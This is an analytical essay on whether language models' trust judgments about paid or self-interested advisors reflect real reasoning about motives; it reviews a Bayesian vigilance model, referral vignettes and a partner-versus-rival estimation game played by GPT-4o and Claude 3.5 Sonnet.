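# Do language models' trust judgments about advisors generalise beyond the scenarios that measure them?

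## What is being judged when a model decides whether to trust an advisor?

Suppose an acquaintance recommends a credit card and will collect a cash referral bonus if you sign up. The recommendation may still be sound, but the bonus gives him a reason to make it whether or not the card suits you. Most people would want to know about the bonus before deciding how much to believe him. Motivational vigilance means adjusting how much you believe a speaker to account for what the speaker wants and stands to gain.

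Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read a lot of advice of this kind when they summarise reviews and compare offers, and some can make purchases for a user. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the referral situation from psychology and presents it to models as a vignette, a short invented situation that a person or a model answers questions about. The vignette describes an advisor (whoever gives the recommendation), his relation to the listener, and the bonus. Sensible answers might come from a general ability to read motives or from a habit tied to a few familiar stories, and telling which requires some care about what the questions measure.

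### Competence, benevolence and incentive

An advisor may recommend the wrong credit card because he knows little about cards, or because he cares more about his bonus than your interest payments and keeps quiet about a better one. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from this distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance*. On their account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with her present audience. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because she then has more to gain from being believed, though she knows just as much about prints.

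Joan's case suggests dividing motives further, as the psychologists Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths do in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. They use "benevolence" in a narrower sense, to mean the weight that an advisor gives to the listener's gain rather than his own. They write it as λ, which runs from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). The incentive is what the advisor receives if the listener follows the advice. How much each matters depends on the other. A devoted parent may ignore a thousand-dollar bonus, while a selfish stranger with no bonus in view has no reason to push a bad card, but no particular reason to look for a good one either. Oktar and his co-authors combine the two quantities in a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a listener should shift a belief in the light of evidence. Wu and colleagues use this "rational model"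 as their standard of good judgment.

A test of motivational vigilance has to control for the advisor's competence. In the referral vignette, the advisor claims to have researched cards thoroughly, which keeps his apparent knowledge roughly constant while the relationship and the bonus vary. Competence and motives are harder to separate when the advisor is a professional. One of the medical vignettes that Wu and colleagues use includes both "a doctor you found online" and "a recommended doctor", and a listener who trusts the recommended doctor more may be assuming greater skill rather than better motives.

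Vigilance also differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers without hesitation because everyone keeps half an eye on where the others are going. A vigilant listener should therefore sometimes believe a paid advisor more readily. If the card company splits the bonus between the advisor and the new customer, the two share a payoff, so the advisor gains when the listener does well and a large bonus no longer counts against the advice. A model that discounted every paid recommendation would look vigilant in the ordinary referral case but would misjudge this one.

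A listener can also reject a recommendation because of its content. If the advisor describes a card as having no fees and then mentions its annual fee, the listener can doubt the claim without considering who made it. Sperber and colleagues distinguish deciding whom to believe from deciding what to believe, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies this distinction to language models as source-level and content-level vigilance. Motivational vigilance concerns only the source, so a low opinion of a card is evidence of this vigilance only if the claims about the card stayed the same while the advisor or the bonus changed.

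### Ratings of the advisor, ratings of the card, and actions

"Trust" can refer to several measurements. Wu and colleagues ask models for ratings from 0 to 100. Their trust score rates the advisor's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely self-interested to 100 for someone who cares only about the listener. The name is slightly misleading, since a loving relative who knows nothing about credit cards ought to score high. The incentive score rates how much the bonus would be worth to the advisor. The influence score rates the card itself, from much worse than the alternatives to much better. Each type of question is asked in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its rating of the advisor when it rates the card.

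A single influence score gives little evidence of whether a model trusts an advisor. A model that gives the card 60 may be responding to the advisor, or may rate most credit cards at about 60. The evidence comes from comparing scores for the same card and sales talk when the advisor is a stranger instead of a friend, or stands to gain $1,000 instead of nothing.

A study can also record whether a model acts on the advice by signing up, buying, or changing an earlier answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines vigilance in tasks where models act on advice. A model may rate an advisor as self-interested but the card as excellent, or rate the card poorly but still follow the sign-up link. Neither combination is necessarily a mistake, because selfish people sometimes recommend good cards, and a mediocre card may be good enough for someone in a hurry. But since ratings and actions can differ,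 a study that records only ratings needs separate evidence to support claims about how the model would act.

### How researchers put the question

A prompt is the text given to a model, which here consists of the vignette, a question and the scale for the answer. Direct prompting requires the model to reply with only a number, while chain-of-thought prompting has it write out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues allow 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a direct answer and 750 for an answer with reasoning. The additional text can change the answer because a model produces each token based on all the text before it, including its own reasoning.

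Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, have been further trained to write out such steps without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that people grind and then drown. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean.

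Sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives much the same answer each time. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Because a single answer at temperature 1 may be a fluke, Wu and colleagues asked most of their models each vignette question 40 times.

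They compare the ratings with a standard using Pearson's correlation (r), a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For example, four advisors and four bonus sizes give sixteen combinations, so the plot has sixteen points, each pairing the language model's rating of the card with the value that the rational model prescribes. At r = 0.9, the points lie close to a rising line, which accounts for about 81% of the variation in the ratings (the square of r). At r = 0.2, the points are widely scattered, the line accounts for only 4% of the variation, and knowing the prescribed value hardly helps in guessing the language model's rating.

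The correlation r measures whether ratings rise and fall with the standard but not by how much, which is an important limitation when studying trust. Suppose the standard prescribes 80, 60, 40 and 20 for a partner, a friend, a neighbour and a stranger, and a model answers 53, 52, 51 and 50. The correlation is 1, even though the model barely discounts the stranger's advice relative to the partner's.

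### Behaviour and capacity

A high correlation describes a model's behaviour on the prompts it received. Anyone who wants to rely on the model needs to know about its capacity, meaning whatever in the model would produce the right behaviour on new prompts. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists and psychologists have long called the behaviour "performance" and the capacity "competence". We use "capacity" here because "competence" already refers to the advisor's knowledge.

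Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a capacity as a system's computational ability to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Passing or failing a test doesn't settle whether a system has the capacity, just as a student can pass by cheating or fail from nerves despite knowing the material. In their machine example, a program with an enormous table of memorised sums can answer every question in the table but has no capacity for addition, because it has no way to work out a sum outside the table. A network that has learned a general procedure does have the capacity, even if no human adds that way.

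In the referral vignette, word associations could play the role of the memorised table. Language models' training text probably contains plenty of stories in which the stranger on commission is dishonest and the mother is not. A model could learn from them to associate a few words with a low rating. Its ratings for the sixteen combinations of advisor and bonus might match those of a model that weighs benevolence against incentive, but the two models would give different answers if both parties shared the bonus.

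Failures need the same caution. Millière and Rathkopf describe auxiliary factors, which lower a system's performance but are unrelated to the capacity being tested. Requiring a bare number within ten tokens could be one, since a model might distinguish good motives from bad and still use a 0-to-100 scale poorly. A long advertisement that mentions the advisor's payment once, in passing, is harder to classify. If the model's rating ignores the payment, the surrounding text could be an auxiliary factor. But noticing who is paying whom is arguably a large part of vigilance, in which case missing the payment is a failure of vigilance itself. Their test is whether the extra demand is conceptually independent of the capacity. The number format is clearly independent, but I would not say the same of having to find the payment in a long text. The definition of an auxiliary factor does not settle either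 case by itself.

They also warn against treating any departure from the human way of solving a problem as a lack of capacity. For trust judgments, then, agreement with human answers is a different finding from agreement with the rational model. A language model could match people's ratings closely, including their quirks, and fit the rational model less well.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes a debate over whether distinguishing competence from performance is productive for language models. It suggests that, if the distinction applies, a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, while its answers to prompts are performance. The distinction has a practical use in studying how models treat advice, because nobody can test a model beforehand on every offer of advice it will receive. Whether a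 test measures the trait it is named after is a question of construct validity, and a good score on the test is not enough to answer it.

### Where a result may or may not carry over

"Generalisation" is too vague a word until one says what changes between the old case and the new one. A result from the referral vignette might carry over, or fail to carry over, to any of these:

- New stimuli of the same kind, for instance a bonus of $250 where the original vignette had $100, or a different name for the card.
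- Another payoff structure, meaning the rule that says who gets a reward. The parties may split a bonus, or a game may pay both players together or only the better one.
- Another subject domain, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug and takes money from its manufacturer, or an estate agent on commission.
- Another role for the model, which may decide for itself or assist a user who has received the recommendation.
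- Natural text. A real sponsored message is longer and chattier than a vignette, and the listener usually has to guess what the advisor earns from it.
- Action. Here the model has to do something on the strength of the advice, often as an agent. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model and connects it to outside tools.

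The order does not rank these moves by difficulty, since a model might respond sensibly to a friend's credit-card tip and badly to a doctor's prescription, or the reverse. Some of the moves also change several things at once. Between a vignette and a sponsored video, the length of the text changes, a channel with thousands of viewers replaces the friend, and the exact sum of money disappears. If the ratings then drift away from the standard, we can't tell from the drift alone which change caused it. Changing the role isolates a single factor much better. Wu and colleagues do this mostly by replacing "you" with "I" in the prompt, so that the user tells the story while the card, the advisor and the bonus stay the same. A large shift in a model's rating of the card after that edit would be hard to justify, because the offer is the same whoever describes it.

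## How much should an advisor's reward change what a listener believes?

A stranger who earns $1,000 from a credit-card referral deserves less belief than one who earns nothing. Judging whether a particular rating is too trusting or too suspicious requires a figure for how much less, which the rational model provides. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) first derived the model in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* and tested it only on credit cards. Their later work, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, fitted it to the judgments of much larger groups and added property and medicine.

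### From the advisor's motives to the listener's belief

The model grew out of the Rational Speech Acts framework, which treats conversation as two people reasoning about each other. Oktar and colleagues illustrate it with a dog owner who says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal". Both are true, but a listener who relied only on the literal meaning of "my pet is a mammal" could not tell whether the pet was a dog or an elephant. A listener who also assumes that the owner wants to be understood can infer the animal from his choice of words.

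In the original framework the speaker wants to inform. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, added a speaker who also considers what the listener will do. Models in this tradition usually assume a fully cooperative speaker, while models of deception tend to assume an outright opponent. An advisor with a referral bonus is typically somewhere in between, and λ, his benevolence, fixes where. Write R_L(a) for what the listener gains by taking action a, and R_S(a) for what the advisor gains if she takes it. The advisor then values the action at

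R_Joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

In a criminal trial, a defendant gains from a juror's vote to acquit whether or not he is guilty, so his R_S for that vote is large. An eyewitness has almost nothing at stake, so R_S is near zero and only the first term is left. Even a fairly selfish eyewitness therefore leans towards the helpful answer.

Next comes the advisor's choice of what to say. He imagines a naive listener who takes recommendations at face value, works out the joint reward he can expect from each possible utterance u, and chooses among them with probability

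P_S(u) ∝ exp(β × expected R_Joint after saying u)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This rule is called a softmax. It favours the better options without always picking the best, and the precision β controls how strongly. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes the extremes for a cooperative speaker: with a precision of zero he picks at random among the true things he could say, and as the precision grows without limit he says only what serves his aim best.

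The vigilant listener runs this process in reverse, using Bayes' rule. She considers how likely the advisor would have been to say what he said if the card were good for her, and how likely if it were not:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L)

The last factor is what the listener believed before hearing the advice. If she is unsure about the bonus or the advisor's benevolence, she averages over the possibilities. In the simplest case, she knows both and is unsure only about the quality of the card.

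A large bonus weakens the advice through what statisticians call explaining away. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes this as a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need for another. Water on the window might come from rain or from a sprinkler. If you notice that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely than it seemed before, even if the sprinkler comes on regardless of the weather. A recommendation likewise has two possible causes, that the card suits the listener and that it pays the advisor. Learning about the bonus makes it less likely than it seemed before that the card suits the listener, even if the company pays the same bonus on good cards and bad ones.

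### Two cards and a bonus

This illustration uses made-up numbers and is much simpler than the model that the psychologists fitted to people. There are two cards, A and B. Each is good (worth 1 to the listener) or bad (worth 0) with equal chance, independently of the other. A is strictly better in only one of the four equally likely combinations, so the probability that A is the better card is 0.25 before any advice. The advisor can recommend either card, and he imagines a naive listener who will take whichever one he names. His precision β is 5. Only card A pays him the full bonus, which is worth 1 to him.

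When the advisor can recommend either A or B, the softmax depends only on D, the joint reward from A minus the joint reward from B. He recommends A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5D)).

Take a stranger with λ = 0.2 and no bonus.

1. If A is good and B is bad, D = 0.2 and he recommends A with probability 0.73.
2. If A is bad and B is good, D = −0.2 and the probability is 0.27.
3. If both are good or both are bad, D = 0 and he in effect tosses a coin, so the probability is 0.50 in each of these two cases.
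4. The listener hears him recommend A. All four combinations started out equally likely, so her new belief that A is better is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27 + 0.50 + 0.50) = 0.37.

The bonus adds (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8 to the joint reward from A in every combination, so D becomes 1.0 where A is better, 0.6 where B is better, and 0.8 in the two ties. The stranger now recommends A with probability 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.98 respectively, and the listener's belief is 0.99 / 3.90 = 0.25, the same as before he spoke. She learns almost nothing from his recommendation because he was very likely to recommend A whatever the cards were.

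For a friend with λ = 0.8, the same bonus adds only 0.2. He still hardly ever recommends A when B is better, though the money sways him when the cards are equal.

| | Stranger, no bonus | Stranger, full bonus | Friend, no bonus | Friend, full bonus | Stranger, shared payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance he recommends A if A is better | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| If the cards are equal | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
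| If B is better | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Listener's belief that A is better, after the advice | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The beliefs look low because the cards tie half the time. Even a perfectly devoted and precise advisor could raise the belief only from its starting point of 0.25 to 0.50, so the unpaid friend's 0.49 is close to the maximum. The bonus removes nearly all of the increase produced by the stranger's advice and about two-fifths of the increase produced by the friend's. The effect isn't proportional to the size of the bonus, since a bonus half as large already lowers the belief from 0.37 to 0.28 when the advisor is a stranger.

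In the last column, the stranger is paid whatever the listener gains from the card she takes. R_S and R_L are then equal, so λ drops out of the joint reward and a selfish stranger recommends the same cards as an altruistic one. A bonus that previously lowered the listener's belief to 0.25 now raises it to 0.50.

That result depends on the stranger being paid for either card. If he is paid only for A, and only if A turns out to be good, he has a reason to push A when both cards are good. The listener's belief that A is strictly better is then 0.36, about the same as with no bonus, but her belief that A is good rises from 0.62 to 0.72. Anyone designing a shared-payoff test therefore has to specify what the advisor would have earned from the alternatives, and whether the question is if a card is good or if it is better than the other.

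### Do people discount advice this way?

In the first test of the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people about credit cards. People rated a card higher when the person recommending it seemed more altruistic, and lower as his bonus grew. The bonus lowered ratings less for the more altruistic characters. With a stranger, ratings dropped below the neutral midpoint, so people thought the card was probably worse than others. The two-card example can't reproduce this, because there a paid stranger's advice becomes worthless but never counts against the card. The study's simulations left out the possibility that the card was actively bad. Perhaps participants suspected that companies pay the largest bonuses on their worst products, which would make the bonus itself evidence against the card.

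The first of the two experiments in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* had 626 participants in the United States and preregistered its hypotheses and analyses. Each participant judged recommendations for a credit card, a house or a prescription, and saw all sixteen combinations of four informants and four incentives for that domain. For the credit card, the informants were a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner, and the possible bonuses were $0, $10, $100 and $1,000. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the recommended option was much better for them than the alternatives.

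Afterwards, participants rated how much each informant cared about their well-being and how attractive each incentive would be. The researchers scaled these ratings to between 0 and 1 and used them in the model as λ and R_S. The model therefore takes as given how much each participant thinks a neighbour cares about her, and determines only how she should combine that opinion with the bonus.

Averaged over participants, the model's predictions correlated closely with people's judgments across the sixteen combinations, at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription. Benevolence raised belief in the recommendation and incentives lowered it. The two also interacted as Equation 1 of the model (the joint reward) implies. A payment from a drug company lowered belief in a prescription less when the prescriber was the patient's mother than when the prescriber was a doctor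 who cared less about the patient. The interaction coefficient was positive for both people and the model, but much larger for people (2.18 against 0.21).

A much cruder rule does about as well, which makes these correlations less decisive than they look. The rule subtracts the informant's incentive from his benevolence, λ − R_S, without considering what he would have said under other circumstances. The researchers compared the two models using the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model predicts data, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better, and the crude rule scored 31,772 to the other model's 32,432. The two explain almost the same share of the variation (.319 and .317), so the AIC gap comes from tiny differences added up over about 10,000 judgments.

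The Bayesian model did better in a follow-up analysis that looked only at how much each increase in the bonus changed a rating. Subtraction implies that raising the bonus from $0 to $10 reduces belief in a friend as much as belief in a stranger, but participants' adjustments depended on who was speaking. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the two models' predictions correlate at .85 over the whole dataset. The experiment is poorly suited to distinguishing the models because a larger bonus always gives participants less reason to believe the advisor.

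### When the advisor gains only if the listener does

When the advisor and listener share a payoff, a larger bonus should make the listener trust a recommendation more. This case distinguishes listeners who ask why the advisor would make the recommendation from those who follow the rule "paid advice is worse advice" and still trust it less as the bonus grows. Wellman and Henrion analyse the general case, in which confirming one cause can also increase belief in another.

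The second experiment, also preregistered, changed the three vignettes accordingly and recruited 555 new people. In the card vignette, the company split the bonus equally between the person recommending the card and the person signing up. In the property vignette, good houses whose owners needed to sell quickly carried both high commissions and steep discounts. In the medical vignette, the drug company paid doctors based on their past success in treating patients.

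Before the sixteen judgments, the researchers checked that participants understood this arrangement. Participants read a summary of it, then rated whether a large reward for the advisor would benefit them, on a nine-point scale from certain benefit to certain cost. They were told whether they were right, read a further explanation and answered again. The researchers excluded 83 people who still had not grasped that the rewards went together. The results therefore describe people who can use a payoff structure after it has been explained to them, which is easier than spotting it unaided.

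The model needed a new ingredient as well, a parameter ρ that expresses how closely the two parties' rewards move together. When ρ is zero or positive, the chance that the option is good for the listener, given an advisor's reward of x, is

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρx

At ρ = 0, the formula gives 0.5 regardless of the reward, as in the first experiment. At ρ = 1, it gives x, so the listener's prospects match the advisor's. A similar formula covers negative values of ρ, where one side gains when the other loses.

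Larger incentives now made people believe the recommendation more. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at .96 in all three domains. The subtraction rule's correlations were −.59 for the credit card, −.21 for the house and −.49 for the prescription, so the rule tended to give higher ratings where people gave lower ones. The AIC comparison also reversed and now favoured the Bayesian model, at 30,334 against 30,744 for the rule, despite the penalty for its two additional parameters.

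The researchers concede that the rule would fit the second experiment well if it added the incentive instead of subtracting it. But that version would fail in the first experiment, and no single rule of this form works in both. People might still switch between two simple rules according to the situation. The researchers reply that such switching would be useful only to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian answer. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of good judgment, but it doesn't establish how people actually make their judgments. No one took part in both experiments, so the reversal appears between groups and not within one person's answers.

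More specifically, the advisor's reward in these vignettes can itself give the listener a reason to follow the advice. If the company splits a $1,000 bonus equally, the listener receives $500 by signing up, which makes the card a better deal even if she found it herself. A steep discount likewise makes the house a better deal, and that vignette's question had also changed from whether the house was a good fit to whether it was a good deal. In the formula too, with ρ = 0.5, the chance that the option is good rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as the advisor's reward goes from 0 to 1, before the advisor says anything. In the medical vignette, a high payment shows that the doctor has cured many patients, so a reader might trust his skill more without thinking better of his motives.

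The experiment therefore rules out a fixed habit of discounting paid advice, but higher ratings alone do not show reasoning about motives. In the two-card example, the stranger's payment does not change the cards, and belief rises only because he has a new reason to choose well. A vignette with that structure would test reasoning about motives more cleanly. Participants in the credit-card experiment may still have kept the informant in mind, since a larger shared bonus raised their ratings more when he was close to them. The model did not predict this difference, and the researchers suggest that people may doubt a stranger's account of how the bonus works more than a partner's.

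### The model as a standard of good judgment

When Wu and colleagues grade a language model, they use its own trust and incentive scores as λ and R_S. This tests whether a rater's opinions are consistent with each other. A rater who thought that strangers were devoted to her and that her partner cared only about himself could score perfectly if she then believed the stranger and doubted the partner.

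Three parameters that the researchers fitted to participants' answers partly determine how demanding the test is. Two are precisions, one for the speaker and one for the naive listener, who in the full model doesn't always follow the advice. The third, κ, is an exponent applied to λ, because people may not use the benevolence scale evenly. With κ = 2, for example, a benevolence rating of 0.5 counts as 0.25. These allowances are reasonable, but with them the theory alone doesn't determine how far a given bonus should lower belief. In the two-card example, an unpaid stranger's advice raises belief to 0.37 when β is 5, but would leave it at 0.25 if β were 0.

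The near-perfect correlations also come from only sixteen averages per domain. Averaging over a couple of hundred people removes most of the noise in individual answers, and any sensible rule whose output rises with benevolence and falls with incentives will fit sixteen points in a four-by-four grid fairly well. A correlation of .9 would be slightly low for group averages but unusually high for one person's answers. For single participants in the first experiment, the correlation with the model averaged .60 and was positive for 85% of them. In the second, it averaged .41 and was positive for 78%.

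The equations have no term for the advisor's competence. They assume he knows which card is better, so the only doubt is whether he will say so. The 77 participants in the first study rated how competent each character was at judging credit cards, but the model cannot use those ratings. A listener might sensibly discount a stranger's tip because strangers know nothing about her finances, but under the model, this can only count as distrust of the stranger's motives or as error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a complete standard would have to combine competence with motivation.

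The model also assumes that the listener knows the exact bonus and has at least a settled opinion of the advisor, though she would often lack this information. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) points out that outside experiments people usually have to infer a speaker's motives from what he says, and it describes a listener who works out the facts and the speaker's bias together. It also considers a speaker who knows that his audience is doing this, whereas the advisor in the rational model always assumes that the listener will take him at his word. A salesman who expects suspicion might admit to a small drawback to look honest, and a listener who followed the model would not recognise the tactic.

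Advice can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They develop a separate Bayesian model for this selective truth-telling. The vignettes about cards, houses and drugs don't cover it, because the advisor in them just declares one option best.

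People agree with the rational model in these vignettes, but they aren't necessarily ideal judges elsewhere. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had learners guess a rectangle's size and position from clues, and varied the intentions of whoever supplied the clues. They report limits in how well people reason about random and deliberately misleading evidence. A language model that answered as people do in such tasks could be repeating their mistakes.

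## Do models trust a partner more than a rival?

The rational model calculates how much a listener should discount advice, given the advisor's benevolence and bonus. A more basic test of vigilance needs neither quantity. It measures whether the listener responds differently to a number someone chose to tell her than to one she happened to see, and whether it matters to her if the other person wants her to succeed.

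In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) built a game around these differences to explain egocentric discounting, the tendency of people in experiments to give other people's answers less weight than would benefit them. They hypothesised that people discount others' answers when they expect those answers to be unreliable.

### The game with people

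Two players see each picture of blue and yellow circles for two seconds and estimate the number of blue circles minus the number of yellow ones. Player 1 goes first with easy pictures, and player 2 then gets hard ones with the same answers. After her first guess, player 2 sees a number from player 1 and can revise. The number is either advice, which player 1 wrote for her and could falsify, or spied information, which is player 1's real answer, seen without his choosing to share it. Player 1 has the easier picture in both cases, so his competence stays roughly constant while his opportunity to deceive her changes.

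Watson and Morgan also varied whether the payoffs were cooperative, competitive or neutral. People gave the least honest advice in the competitive condition. They were also most suspicious there, as player 1's numbers (advice and spied answers combined) influenced player 2 least.

When player 2 could not choose between seeing advice and spying on player 1's answer, spied answers influenced her slightly more than advice. Wu and colleagues report human averages of 0.37 for spied answers and 0.34 for advice. These are the fractions of the distance player 2 moved from her first guess towards player 1's number. For example, if she first guessed 2, saw a 6 and settled on 4, she moved half the distance, or 0.5.

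When player 2 could choose what to see, the order reversed: advice influenced players more than spied answers did, whatever the payoff structure, even though players preferred to spy. Watson and Morgan had not expected this. Selection may explain it, since a player who asks for advice when she could have spied probably already trusts the other player. The language models played only the version without a choice, so nobody knows whether they would show the same reversal.

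### The same game with two language models

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the game, with the same model as both players. For each combination of model, payoff structure and prompting method (direct or chain-of-thought), they ran 30 trials over the same 20 pairs of images, in a new order each time. In the cooperative version, both players received $1 for every question that at least one of them answered correctly. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers received money, earning $1 for each correct answer. There was no neutral version, so the results can't separate extra trust in a partner from extra suspicion of a rival.

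A two-second limit would not make a model uncertain, so the researchers made the images harder to read. They added translucent squares, rectangles and triangles and increased the colour saturation. Player 2's images had more added shapes and higher saturation, and were rotated. In one pair of images, player 1 saw three blue circles and six yellow ones, while player 2 saw five blue and eight yellow, so the answer was −3 for both. The noise made the task harder for the models than the time limit had made it for people. People playing as player 2 got 55% of their first guesses right, compared with 41–43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16–18% for GPT-4o.

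Both models moved significantly further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further under cooperative payoffs than under competitive ones, and the payoff structure affected them more than it affected people. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have a basic capacity for motivational vigilance.

The significance tests support a narrower claim than they would in a study of people. Thirty runs of GPT-4o differ only in the randomly sampled tokens and the order of the images, while thirty people would differ in temperament and experience. A reliable difference across the runs shows how GPT-4o responds to these prompts, but it is weak evidence about any other model.

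A good judge of motives should also trust advice less when it comes from a rival, but trust spied answers about equally whether they come from a rival or a partner. A rival has a reason to give false advice, but no reason to falsify his own answers, because he needs correct ones to win. Wu and colleagues plot all four combinations of payoff and information, but they discuss only the two overall comparisons. A model would produce both of those results if it trusted everything from a rival a little less and trusted advice a little less than spied answers, whoever the source was. It could do this without connecting the rival's motive with the one kind of information he can falsify.

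Another difficulty is that advice and spied answers can be different numbers. Suppose player 1, as a rival, leaves the advice "15" for a picture of thirteen circles. Player 2 can reject 15 as impossible without considering player 1's motives. This would be vigilance about the content of the advice rather than its source, but it would still lower the average influence of advice. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models gave false advice as player 1, so we can't easily tell how much this matters. A cleaner experiment would show player 2 the same number twice, once described as advice and once as a spied answer.

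### What the cooperative payoff rewards

The models moved further towards a partner's number than a rival's, although the rule in this game rewards something else. The greater movement looks like the sensible response to shared interests, and it resembles what happened in the vignettes with a split bonus, where a larger reward for the advisor made people believe him more.

Both players get paid if either one answers correctly, so player 2 gains nothing by repeating player 1's answer. Suppose she spies that he answered 7, and she now thinks that 7 is correct with probability 60% and 6 with probability 15% (the numbers are invented). If she also answers 7, the pair has a 60% chance of winning the dollar. If she answers 6, the chance is 75%, because either number would win it. She should therefore trust her partner's answer enough to choose a number near it, but not the same number. By the same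 logic, a partner's most useful advice might be his second choice.

She has a better reason to copy a spied answer when she is competing, because if the answer is correct, copying it stops player 1 from gaining a lead on that question. A player who cared only about the money might therefore copy a rival's spied answers more often than a partner's, even if she believed both equally.

The models' overall tendency went the other way. Two explanations fit the data. The models may have treated a correct guess as the goal, whatever the payment rule, and believed a partner more because he had less reason to mislead them, which would be a fair example of motivational vigilance. Or they may have associated the language of sharing with trust and the language of winning with distrust, without working out what either rule implied for the number on the screen. If the rule instead paid both players for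 every correct answer either gave, copying a reliable partner would be the right choice, and influence would be a better measure of belief.

### Is more influence less vigilance?

Chain-of-thought prompting made the models follow player 1 more closely. With written reasoning, they moved more than 60% of the way towards his number in three of the four combinations of model and information type. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the human figures of 34% and 37%, and suggest that written reasoning can unintentionally increase trust in what others provide.

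The comparison is less worrying because people are not good at this, and the human figures are typical of a known bias towards one's own judgment. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* also found an average of 0.37, in a game where participants could revise an estimate after learning a peer's, and interprets it as people placing more weight on their own information than on the peer's. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants trusted their own judgment over the adviser's even when no difference in accuracy justified it, and missed accuracy gains averaging 13%. Suspicion can be harmful as well. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, players with conflicting interests played a game together. On 13% of trials, the players with weaker evidence rejected honest, cooperative suggestions and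 insisted on the wrong answer, to their own detriment.

The models also had better reasons to defer than people did. GPT-4o got fewer than one in five first guesses right, and its prompt included the fact that player 1 had seen a simpler image. In the study of peers' estimates, people too relied more on the peer when they were less certain of their own answer. Moving 60% of the way towards a better-informed player's number might be reasonable for GPT-4o, and perhaps even too little when that number was a spied answer.

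Wu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They checked whether a model moved less when its first guess had been correct, and found no significant difference in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o with written reasoning and spied answers. They argue from this that the gap in accuracy between models and people is not a concern. But a model that can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones would treat both alike, and might still defer less if the circles were easier to see. A direct test would give the models easier images and measure how far they moved.

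It isn't clear that people's general reluctance to use others' answers has much to do with vigilance. In *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026), 240 adults in the United Kingdom learned which of two crops paid better, either by trying them or by copying other players. They then chose between the crop they had picked as better and a guaranteed payment. If people regarded copied knowledge as riskier, those who had copied should have taken the guaranteed payment more often, but there was no significant difference. The players they copied could not lie, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a deceitful rival. But it does suggest that low average influence can have causes other than mistrust.

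For these reasons, the average level of influence is weak evidence about how vigilant people or models are. A change in influence when only the other player's motives change is much better evidence, as long as nothing else in the prompt encourages it.

### The wording of the instructions

Wu and colleagues' prompts do encourage it. The introduction, which is the same under both payoff structures, begins "You are playing against an opponent". In the cooperative condition, a model therefore reads that it has an opponent and then that the two will be paid together. The word appears again in every question, where player 2 reads that it has "peeked" at its opponent's guess or that its opponent has left some advice.

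The instructions also come close to stating which kind of information deserves more trust. They emphasise to player 2 that spying always reveals what player 1 really guessed, though the guess may be wrong, and that advice does not have to be honest. A model that then gives more weight to the spied answer may have inferred that people sometimes lie to those they want to influence. It may equally have followed the warning in the instructions, which requires no understanding of when people lie.

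Player 2's instructions, as printed in the paper, also contradict each other. The introduction for both players says that the opponent will answer later and see a more obstructed image, which makes sense only for player 1. Player 2 then reads that the opponent has already answered and saw a simpler image. If the models received exactly this text, some of their answers may reflect confusion about who knew more, and that matters a great deal when deciding whether to defer.

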